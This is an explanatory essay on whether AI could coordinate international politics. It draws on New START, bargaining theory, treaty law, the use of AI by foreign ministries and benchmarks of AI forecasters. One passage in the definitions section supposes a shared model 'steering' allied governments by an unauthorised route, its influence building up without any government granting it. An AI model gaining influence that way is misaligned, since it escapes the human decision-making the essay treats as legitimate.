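# Whether AI systems can coordinate global politics, and what would have to change for them to do so

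## How states coordinate, and what it would mean for AI to do it

International coordination is the work of getting governments to act together, for example by agreeing on arms limits, tariffs, sanctions or which of them will send troops. No higher authority can make them keep these agreements, so each government has to judge what the others want, what they would accept and whether they will still honour a deal in five years. Diplomats, ministers, intelligence analysts and legislators do this work now.

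The idea that AI might take over some of this coordination predates the current technology. *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, foresaw AI that would check compliance with arms treaties and forecast the other side's positions in a negotiation. Its contributors thought it "safe to assume" that AI would inform leaders, not replace them. They were thinking mainly of systems that find patterns in data. The systems at issue today are language models, which are trained to predict text and can converse, reason and use tools such as a search engine. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. While a language model can draft a treaty clause on request, an agent given a goal such as "find terms both delegations might accept" can search for each side's past statements, write a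 proposal, test it against those statements and revise it.

### One treaty from first contact to expiry

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, went through every stage of coordination. Most of the dates and numbers below come from *The New START Treaty* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

In April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev met in London and announced talks on "the reduction and limitation of strategic offensive arms". That phrase left out missile defences, shorter-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage, so the presidents had limited the scope of the talks before anyone negotiated numbers. In July they set ranges of 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads for each side.

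Each side also had to predict what the other would do, and some of those predictions still can't be checked. American critics argued in 2010 that Russia would probably cut its forces with or without a treaty. When the treaty took effect, Russia reported 1,537 deployed warheads, already under the final limit. But its count then rose to 1,796 by September 2016 and fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018, which suggests that the limit had some effect, though nobody can observe what Russia would have done without it.

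The bargaining was fast for a nuclear arms treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, recalled in Stanford FSI's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal* that such treaties usually take years and that her team had from April to December 2009, when the previous treaty expired. The two countries signed four months late, on 8 April 2010, and agreed to limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total, and 1,550 deployed warheads.

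Those numbers mean little without rules for counting, which the countries also have to negotiate. The 1991 START treaty assigned every missile of a given type a fixed number of warheads. New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, but it counts every nuclear bomber as one warhead, although some American bombers could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would find none, and the negotiators had to pick a number. Gottemoeller said in NTI's *Risky Business* that the Obama administration had not quite understood how long parts of the text would take, especially the inspection protocol.

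New START could bind the two countries only after each had ratified it, which means confirming after signature that it accepted the treaty. The US Senate held more than 20 hearings and approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, approved it by 350 to 96 in January 2011, and the treaty entered into force that February. Delay alone can stop a treaty at this stage. The Senate approved an earlier treaty, START II, in January 1996. The Russian parliament did not vote until 2000, and by then the two governments had added a protocol that also needed ratification. The Senate never voted on the new version, and START II never took effect.

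The two sides then monitored each other through inspections, and used satellites to check what the inspections didn't cover. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. In ten of the yearly inspections, the host country listed the warheads on every missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile at random to check. Inspectors didn't have to count the whole arsenal, because any extra warhead carried some risk of exposure.

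Enforcement was the weak point. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022, and in February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The State Department (2025) called the suspension legally invalid and listed Russia's violations, while noting that Russia still claimed to respect the central limits. No higher body could compel Russia to let the inspectors back in. The treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump wants a successor that includes China, but China has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept a cap (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Putin remarked that their declaration would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump,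 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### Why states miss deals that would benefit both

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that states' interests usually leave room for a deal, even when the states are on the edge of war. War destroys things, so two states that foresee the outcome of a war could divide the stakes in line with it and avoid the destruction. Fearon asked what stops them from making such a deal.

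Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50 to war. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 30, so A must get less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to war, and these deals make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *a* and *b* (as shares of the prize), the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

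The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries and that the stakes are divisible. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, since states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible.

Now suppose A is too confident and puts its chance of winning at 0.85. It then values war at 75 and demands at least that much. B still puts A's chance at 0.6 and offers at most 70, so there is no deal both would sign, although the true odds have not changed. With combined costs of 20, the range of acceptable deals disappears if A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than 0.2. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff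 put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Russians saw no need for real concessions and turned down repeated Japanese offers.

Sharing information may not settle a disagreement between states, partly because analysts can read the same facts about a complicated world differently. Better analysis could narrow those differences, and an AI system that both sides trusted might help. Fearon's argument focuses on a harder obstacle, private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misstate. Japan could not prove that its army was good by saying so, because any country would say the same, and it could not explain its war plan without spoiling it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin,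 where the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Uncertainty about resolve can make it rational to risk a war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose that in the territory example both sides know A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 (probability 0.4) or 30 (probability 0.6). If A asks for 70, B gives way in either case. If A asks for 90, B gives way only if its cost is 30, and otherwise fights. Since war is worth 50 to A, asking for 90 yields an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, which is more than the certain 70. A therefore does best to make the larger demand and accept a 40 percent chance of war. A cannot learn B's cost by asking, because B will claim the low figure either way. B can make its claim credible by doing something a less determined state would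 not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but such steps also make war more likely.

Even honest states with perfect information can fail to reach a deal if one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once circumstances change. This is Fearon's other mechanism, the commitment problem. Suppose a territory yields 100 a year for two years, the winner of a war keeps it for both, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A has a 0.3 chance of winning now but a 0.9 chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B. If B waits, it will gain nothing by fighting next year (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so A can take that year's whole yield. The most A can offer B for peace is therefore all 100 this year, which is less than 130, so B attacks. Both would prefer a split that gives B 70 each year, since B would get 140 in total and A would get 60, more than the 50 A expects from war. But that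 split requires A to give up 70 next year, when nothing will make it do so.

Over a longer horizon, a smaller shift in power is enough to cause war. Fearon's version has no final year, and the states discount each future year by a factor δ. B attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and *b* is B's cost of war as a share of one year's yield. With δ at 0.9, a rise in A's chances from 0.6 to 0.8 makes B attack even if the war costs B a full year's yield. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

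A more accurate forecast doesn't solve this problem, because both sides already agree on the forecast. Solving it requires changing what A can do next year. An outside power might guarantee the deal, or A might give up part of what is making it stronger. Whether AI can help states coordinate therefore depends partly on what is stopping them, because skill at analysis helps with only some obstacles.

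### The table at home

Fearon treated each state as a single actor with one set of aims, but the American negotiators of New START also had to negotiate with the Senate. Gottemoeller described that negotiation as equal in importance to the one with the Russians, and a reviewer of her book for Russia Matters was struck that her team met as many challenges from the American side as from the Russian side. For example, senior members of Congress wanted missile-test data in the treaty, although its new terms had made such data less relevant.

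Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gave the standard account of how domestic politics constrains international negotiation. A leader sits at two tables at once, with foreign counterparts at one and legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at the other. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is all the agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. A treaty has to fall inside both countries' win-sets. Ratification, in Putnam's broad sense, need not be democratic or involve a formal vote. For example, a labour union can sink a government's deal with its creditors by refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme.

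A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it also strengthens the negotiator who has one. If A's parliament will reject anything below 65, the range of possible deals shrinks from 50–70 to 65–70, so any deal gives A at least 65. American negotiators used this tactic over the Panama Canal, warning the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But if B's parliament will not let A have more than 60, no treaty can pass, even though both governments would prefer either figure to war. A leader may also promise in good faith and then lose the vote at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection. The other side can find this hard to tell from cheating, and a leader who has cheated has every reason to blame parliament.

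Divisions at home can also help states reach agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to extra spending worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Carter undertook to free American oil prices. The three governments did nearly all of this. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority had already wanted the concession and used the foreign pressure to win an argument it had been losing. Chancellor Schmidt privately favoured the extra spending but posed as reluctant to the end. An AI system arranging this deal would have had to work out a balanced package for the three countries and also know who in Bonn, Tokyo and Washington was looking for an excuse to make the concessions.

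### What would count as AI doing it

An AI coordinates global politics when it makes choices that change what two or more governments do jointly, and those choices are its own rather than those of a human who instructed it. This definition is deliberately strict, and even constant use of AI by officials does not by itself meet it. A four-level scale separates lighter forms of AI involvement from coordination.

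| Level | What the AI does | What it could have meant for New START |
|---|---|---|
| Assists | Drafts and summarises for people who decide | Drafting a definition of "deployed launcher" for the US team |
| Represents | Bargains for one state | Trading warhead numbers with the Russian team within limits set in Washington |
| Mediates | Proposes terms to several states | Offering both teams 1,550 warheads as a compromise |
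| Steers | Shapes joint conduct by its own choices | Fixing how bombers count, with nobody on either side weighing the rule |

Governments can give an AI the job of assisting, representing or mediating. Steering is an effect an AI might have while doing any of these jobs, or with no assigned job at all. Only steering amounts to coordinating global politics. An AI could come to steer by an authorised route, in which governments grant it that influence, or by an unauthorised route, in which its influence builds up without any government deciding to grant it.

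Each level also raises three separate questions: whether an AI could do the task (ability), whether anyone allows it to (authority), and whether it is known to have done it (practice). The answers can differ. A model may be able to bargain well while no state lets it take part in negotiations, and an official may paste a confidential draft into a chatbot that the ministry has banned. Ability is the easiest to study in public, although Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, found only 12 directly relevant papers among the 79,954 records they screened. Practice is harder to study because states have strategic reasons to hide how they use AI and vendors have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

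The definition is harder to apply when a minister signs a treaty that a chatbot drafted. The minister is legally responsible for the act, since states authorise people to sign for them, but whether the AI steered depends on what the minister decided. If the minister chose the limits and the chatbot found the words, the chatbot assisted. If the chatbot also chose to count each bomber as one warhead, and neither delegation thought about it, then the AI steered on that clause, and both countries would build their forces around a rule that no human had chosen.

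Two ministries that consult the same model are a harder case. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared vendors and model families can produce correlated failures across ministries and allies. For example, two allied governments might each privately ask the same model whether to impose sanctions on a third. If the model advises caution and both follow its advice, the alliance does nothing. The governments did not negotiate or give the model a role between them, yet it may have decided their joint response. A useful check is whether the response would have changed if one ministry had asked a different model. The shared model made no difference if any competent adviser would have counselled caution on the same facts. But if the advice came from a quirk of that model and both ministries simply followed it, the model steered by the unauthorised route. The definition does not require that the model intended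 the result.

The last case is an AI that carries out a leader's instructions perfectly. If the leader made the choices, the AI does not coordinate global politics, however skilful it is and however large the consequences. But instructions rarely settle everything. If A's leader tells an AI negotiator to refuse anything below 65 and accept the first offer above that, the AI has little left to choose. If the instruction is to get a good deal without starting a war, the AI could settle at 52, hold out for 69, trade territory for a security guarantee, or decide that B is bluffing, and it would be obeying in every case. Ambassadors have always had this kind of latitude, and a government that replaced one with an AI would have to decide how much to give it.

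## What governments let AI do in diplomacy, and who may legally act for a state

No government has publicly given an AI as much discretion as an ambassador. Officials in Washington, Moscow and elsewhere have described how they use AI, and in almost every case a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. This is partly because treaty law allows only a person to sign for a state, but it still lets governments delegate far more than they have so far.

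### Everyday use in foreign ministries

The best-documented system is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. An employee types a question or pastes in a document, StateChat produces text, and the employee decides whether to use it. The department trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, which is publicity for a sponsored webcast. Because that number counts people trained, it is a poor guide to how many use StateChat for anything important. According to the same publicity, employees still need to learn when to question the answers.

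In July 2026 the State Department published a playbook for other federal agencies, with StateChat as the case study. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) lists its seven stages. Groundwork on data and strategy takes two to three years, and two successive test versions take four to six months each. The launch takes four to six weeks, and getting staff to use the tool takes six to eight months. Adding deeper functions, including AI agents, then takes another four to six months, and assessing the results takes six to eight weeks. On this schedule, a ministry starting from nothing would need more than three years before it could begin adding agents. These figures come from one large bureaucracy's experience with earlier models, and a small ministry that bought a finished product could probably move faster.

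Some diplomats have built their own AI tools instead of waiting for headquarters. *Leading from the Edge* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 ten teams made ten tools for training in six hours, including chatbots for practising negotiation. They used software their department already had and had no help from developers. The article argues that the most consequential innovation happens at the edge of the department. If that is right, a list of centrally approved systems will understate what diplomats do with AI.

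Other ministries use AI to deal with the public. According to *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), a language model in Britain drafts replies to routine consular emails about lost passports or marriage documents, and an officer approves or edits them. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, to deliver statements on consular matters. The ministry said that people would write and check the statements.

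Slunkin, a former diplomat, also lists drafting bilateral agreements among current uses of AI, but he doesn't name an agreement. His most concrete example is from 2023, when Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting in Spain and compared them with the ones his department had sent. Fick found the two "close enough to be scary."

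### Preparing for talks

Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, has given one of the few first-hand accounts of using AI on the substance of an agreement. On 27 November 2026 he told journalists that one can load data into a model and ask what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like (Prime, *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев*, 2026). He said one can then ask how to make the draft reflect the Russian position more fully and argue for it better, but that people must always check the result.

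He named no negotiation in which he had done this. He also had a reason to praise the method, since he heads Russia's sovereign investment fund and was promoting Russian models, which he said could be used to prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". It is unclear which model he meant. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) noted that he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, a model from the American company xAI. The choice of model matters because a negotiator who asks a foreign company's model how to resolve Russia's concerns reveals those concerns to the company.

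As Dmitriev described it, the AI assists one side and the envoy decides. But he starts by asking the model a very open question. If an envoy adjusts how far the AI's first draft favours Russia without considering what it omits, that draft could narrow the negotiation from the outset, as the presidents' opening announcement did for New START.

In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, completed a recommendation on the ethics of AI that 193 countries had negotiated. A public consultation on the draft brought in 55,000 comments, and UNESCO used AI to integrate them, according to Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the process. She was speaking on a February 2026 panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). The people revising the draft received a consolidated version of the comments, and the member states decided on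 the final text. Ramos did not explain how the AI grouped the comments. The grouping has some influence, because a point absorbed into a broader category may never reach a drafter.

Ramos would have liked more help keeping track of where each country stood. During the talks she noticed that Russia and the United Kingdom had taken the same position. She called the British and asked whether they were happy to share a position with Russia, and they hesitated. An AI could have spotted the overlap sooner, but the call worked because it came from someone the British knew and had to answer.

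The closest public case to mediation by an AI took place in Bonn in July 2025. Negotiators from nine African countries used AI in a live session to structure their priorities and identify shared ground before climate talks, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). African countries usually coordinate their positions in climate talks anyway, so the AI was helping likely partners prepare, and each delegation could reject its output. It is hard to tell from one session whether they would have found the same common ground without it. Others are building tools for similar work, including negotiation tools for the annual climate summits, which Claire Patzig, a computer scientist at a diplomacy data lab, described in Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow*.

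Small delegations may have the most to gain from such tools. Foloppe (2025), in *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, interviewed diplomats at the UN in Geneva and defined a small mission as one with five or fewer diplomats. A small mission receives the same documents as a large one but has fewer people to read them, and some drafts arrive only in English. Such missions often join regional blocs to gain influence, and then have to defend common positions that do not always match their own. A good summary and translation of each draft could allow the Central African Republic, which has four diplomats in Geneva, to take an independent position.

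Foloppe concluded that AI can make small delegations more effective if the tools are well built, the data is safe and the diplomats are trained. He also warned that large delegations have more resources to exploit AI and could pull further ahead. Small missions could then do more than before and still fall further behind. In small missions, as elsewhere, diplomats make the decisions, but a diplomat who shares the work with three colleagues has little time to check an AI summary against the original.

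### An AI minister and an AI cabinet adviser

Two governments have given AI systems titles that suggest real power. Albania's "minister" Diella began as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it ministerial rank (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Its declared mission is to fight corruption in public procurement. Legal authority stayed with a human, because the decree appointing the government in September 2025 made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

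A year later, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged tender-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation is not evidence that the software rigged anything, but whoever builds and maintains such a system could influence what it does. Rama has kept the project, and on 25 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Those aims are domestic, and even if Diella decided every Albanian tender by itself, it would not be coordinating anything between governments.

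The United Arab Emirates announced its Cabinet AI Adviser in early September 2026. Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid presented it while setting the government's priorities for the new season, Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. It is meant to support decision-making and speed up the study and implementation of projects, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*. The system receives information about a project and gives advice, and the ministers make the decision.

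The Emirates have since extended the approach. On 17 September Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest emirate, used an "agentic AI platform" in a meeting for the first time. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools "shaped discussion" of public programmes. The crown prince approved items such as a nurseries project. On 25 November the federal cabinet added another platform, FedAI, for use across government services, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

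Neither the Albanian nor the Emirati system has any publicly known role in relations with other states. The Emirati adviser is more likely to gain one, because the cabinet it serves also deals with foreign affairs. Ministers who come to trust it on domestic projects could consult it on a trade agreement without announcing the change. Such systems might also take over some of a cabinet's own work. According to Slunkin, Kazakhstan's prime minister, Oljas Bektenov, asked "So what will we do?" in 2024 when he watched a demonstration of a system that writes the minutes of cabinet meetings and assigns the follow-up tasks.

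### Who can bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who may act for a state in making a treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Making a treaty involves several acts. Negotiators settle the wording, and the states then adopt the text, authenticate it (confirm, usually by signing or initialling, that this is the final version) and consent to it. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who may represent a state in adoption, authentication and consent. A representative ordinarily produces full powers, a document in which the state's competent authority names a person to act for it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers need no such document for any of these acts. An ambassador can adopt the text of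 a treaty with the host country without one, and a delegate accredited to a conference can do the same for a text adopted there, but neither can consent to a treaty just by holding the post. States can also do without full powers if their practice or the circumstances show that they meant to treat someone as a representative.

All of these routes require a person. The convention doesn't define "person", so a lawyer could argue that a government may name an AI in its full powers. The argument is weak, since the convention's drafters had human officials in mind and states have acted accordingly ever since. Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, so a treaty that rested on an AI's signature would be open to challenge. The other side would have little reason to accept that risk when a minister could sign instead.

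Who drafted a treaty has no bearing on its legal force. Obama and Medvedev could sign New START because of the offices they held, and their signatures would have had the same force if an AI had drafted every clause. A government that came to regret an AI's clause would find it hard to escape. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invalidate its consent because of an error only if the error concerned a fact or situation essential to that consent and the state's own conduct did not contribute to it. A minister's failure to notice how the treaty counts bombers would not qualify, because it would be a careless reading of the text.

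Ratification lets people at home review the text again, but many agreements take effect on signature. In 1975 the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed a declaration on their maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was invalid because the country's Supreme Military Council had never ratified it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2002, finding that Cameroon had no general duty to keep itself informed about Nigeria's constitutional rules.

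Even a spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to his words. A foreign minister who read out an AI-written promise to another state could commit a country in the same way. Leaders already read out AI-written text. Akylbek Japarov, then prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, told a forum in 2023 that an AI had produced much of the speech he had just given, according to Slunkin.

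### What a state could hand over without changing the law

Full powers can also cover negotiation, but Article 7 does not require them for it. A government could therefore already let an AI exchange offers with a foreign delegation, as long as the other side agreed to deal with it and authorised people adopted and signed the resulting text.

| Stage | Who has to act under treaty law | What a state could give an AI now |
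|---|---|---|
| Exchanging offers | Nobody in particular | All of it, if the other side agrees |
| Adopting and authenticating the text | An authorised person | Drafting, comparing translations, recommending acceptance |
| Consenting to the treaty | An authorised person, often after a vote at home | Briefing ministers and legislators |
| Running the treaty | Whoever the treaty names | Choosing sites to inspect, assessing compliance, adjusting technical rules |
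| Withdrawing | A top office-holder or a person with full powers | Recommending withdrawal and drafting the notice |

A state could give away the most power in running a treaty, because states can consent in advance to later decisions. Under New START, a joint commission could change the treaty's protocol without a new ratification if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further by allowing a qualified majority of its members to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits also bind members that voted against them.

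Two governments that share a fishery could use the same device by signing and ratifying a treaty under which an agreed AI system sets each year's total catch between 40,000 and 60,000 tonnes. People would have approved the treaty, but the AI's choice within that range would determine what both countries do. The AI would be steering by the authorised route, and the Vienna Convention would not need amending. A parliament or constitutional court might still object under national law to such an open-ended grant of power, though a narrow range would be easier to defend.

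An AI negotiator could also bind the state to a deal that breaks its secret instructions. In the territory example, A's leader told the negotiator to refuse anything below 65. Under Article 47, a representative who breaks such a limit and signs at 60 still binds the state, unless the state told the other side about the limit beforehand. But A cannot tell B that it would settle for 65 without giving up its chance of getting 69. Governments accept this risk with ambassadors because they trust them. With an AI, they could avoid it by letting the system propose terms but allowing only someone who knows the limit to sign.

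Mostly policy and preference, therefore, keep AI from serving as a negotiator today. At the February 2026 panel, Charlie Pozniak of Harvard's Belfer Center said human authority was the first commitment behind the diplomatic tools his team is designing, according to Digital Watch. He argued that negotiators have to explain why a recommendation shaped a treaty as it did, and that people cannot see how a language model arrived at its advice. RT's *Кандидат на пост Генсека ООН заявила, что ИИ не заменит дипломатов* (2026) reported that María Fernanda Espinosa, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, argued in November 2026 that states cannot hand negotiations over completely, because negotiating means finding mutual understanding and overcoming differences. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* reported that a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts also favoured tools that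 leave the mediator in control. Many of these people belong to the profession that AI would displace, so they know the work well but also have an interest in the answer. Several nuclear-armed states have made a firmer commitment on one subject, pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

A rule that a person must make the decision is easier to adopt than to follow. Robyn Scott, who runs Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, warned the same panel about people "sleeping at the wheel" once an AI has been right often enough for them to stop checking. Her company's survey of 5,000 public servants found that more than 90 percent saw huge possibilities for AI in the public sector, but only 26 percent said they understood their country's ethical frameworks. The survey was not specific to diplomats, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do much better, especially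 where staff cuts push more work onto AI. Treaty law does not protect against this, because a minister's signature has the same force whether the minister studied the text or glanced at an AI's summary of it.

### What stays out of sight

Public research helps little in judging how well these uses work. Pozniak and Sania found 12 directly relevant papers, seven of which use strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as stand-ins for statecraft. Only five test AI on real statecraft, and they cover military decision support, wargames, escalation, bias over territorial disputes, and how models weigh national interests against ethics in international events. None of the five covers drafting an agreement, although Dmitriev and Slunkin both say AI is already used for that.

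The count of 12 is approximate. Pozniak and Sania screened work from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and examined 1,370 candidates more closely. They also checked 500 rejected records and found no paper that belonged on the list. If those 500 were a random sample, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or about 470 of the roughly 78,600 papers that did not make the shortlist. The real number is probably far lower, since a paper on diplomacy usually mentions diplomacy in its abstract. The definition used affects the count more. A looser test that admitted related subjects, such as cyber operations and ordinary commercial negotiation, let through 413 papers.

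Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments and their suppliers may run classified tests. Some uses may be classified too. Ministries are more willing to publicise a consular chatbot than a system that advises on what to concede to a rival, and they are reluctant to admit mistakes with either. The public examples therefore overrepresent harmless and successful uses.

The AI Negotiation Forum, a group of practitioners and researchers, is trying to fill the gap by asking negotiators directly. It scheduled a 30-question survey for October and November 2026 and a public discussion for 10 January 2027. The questions cover everyday tasks, professional judgement, teamwork and the consequences for foreign policy. The organisers promise to anonymise the answers, which could encourage diplomats to admit to using tools their ministries have not approved. But people who volunteer for a survey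 about AI are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

The lack of a public counterexample is fairly good evidence that AI systems rarely or never formally bargain for a state or mediate between two. At least two governments would have to cooperate and keep the secret, and most treaties eventually become public. It is poor evidence that ministers don't privately ask a chatbot whether to accept an offer, because nobody else would need to know.

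## Predicting what states will do and what an action would cause

A minister deciding whether to accept an offer needs to know what the other government will do next and what accepting would cause. AI systems now predict events about as well as the best human forecasters. Researchers know much less about how well these systems predict the consequences of a choice, and the few results so far are worse.

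### How an AI forecaster works

According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process. If a ministry wants to know whether two warring neighbours will sign a ceasefire by 31 March, someone first has to decide what counts as signing, for instance whether a verbal truce would be enough.

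The rest can run without people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes the system built by the company Cassi AI. The system splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the two sides have agreed on a venue, and writes search queries for them. It retrieves recent material and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models each make a forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

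Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives the ceasefire 80 percent and a UN resolution 30 percent, and both happen. The scores are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, which average 0.265. Someone who answered 50 percent to both would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, because the forecaster lost more on the resolution than they gained on the ceasefire.

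Luck plays a large part in a forecaster's score. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. Only the second term is the forecaster's error. Nobody can observe *q* for a real ceasefire, because it happens once or not at all, so it takes many questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

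Averaging several estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. If one model gives an event a 20 percent chance and another gives it 60, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. The squared error of their average forecast, 40 percent, is 0.36. The reduction of 0.04 equals the variance of the two estimates and would be the same if the event had not happened. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the models share.

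### Level with the best people, on the questions asked

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the most direct comparison of human and AI forecasters. Each season, its professional forecasters and a field of AI bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the scores for a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots.

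| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means roughly that the professionals gave the true outcome a 61 percent probability when the bots gave it 50 percent. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 50.1 and 50 percent. The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 94 percent of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, because the gap and the p-value together imply a margin of error of about six points either way. Either side could be somewhat better, but a lead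 as large as the one in 2025 falls outside that margin.

The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, though they had taken nine the season before. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a ministry that averaged every system it could find would do much worse than one that knew which to trust.

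In September 2026 an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Cup is weaker evidence, because anyone can enter and a single winner may have been lucky. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while bots held five of the Cup's top ten places, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches.

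The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the score comes from questions that a program generates from public data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflict, and half from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger projected in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that AI would catch up in late 2026.

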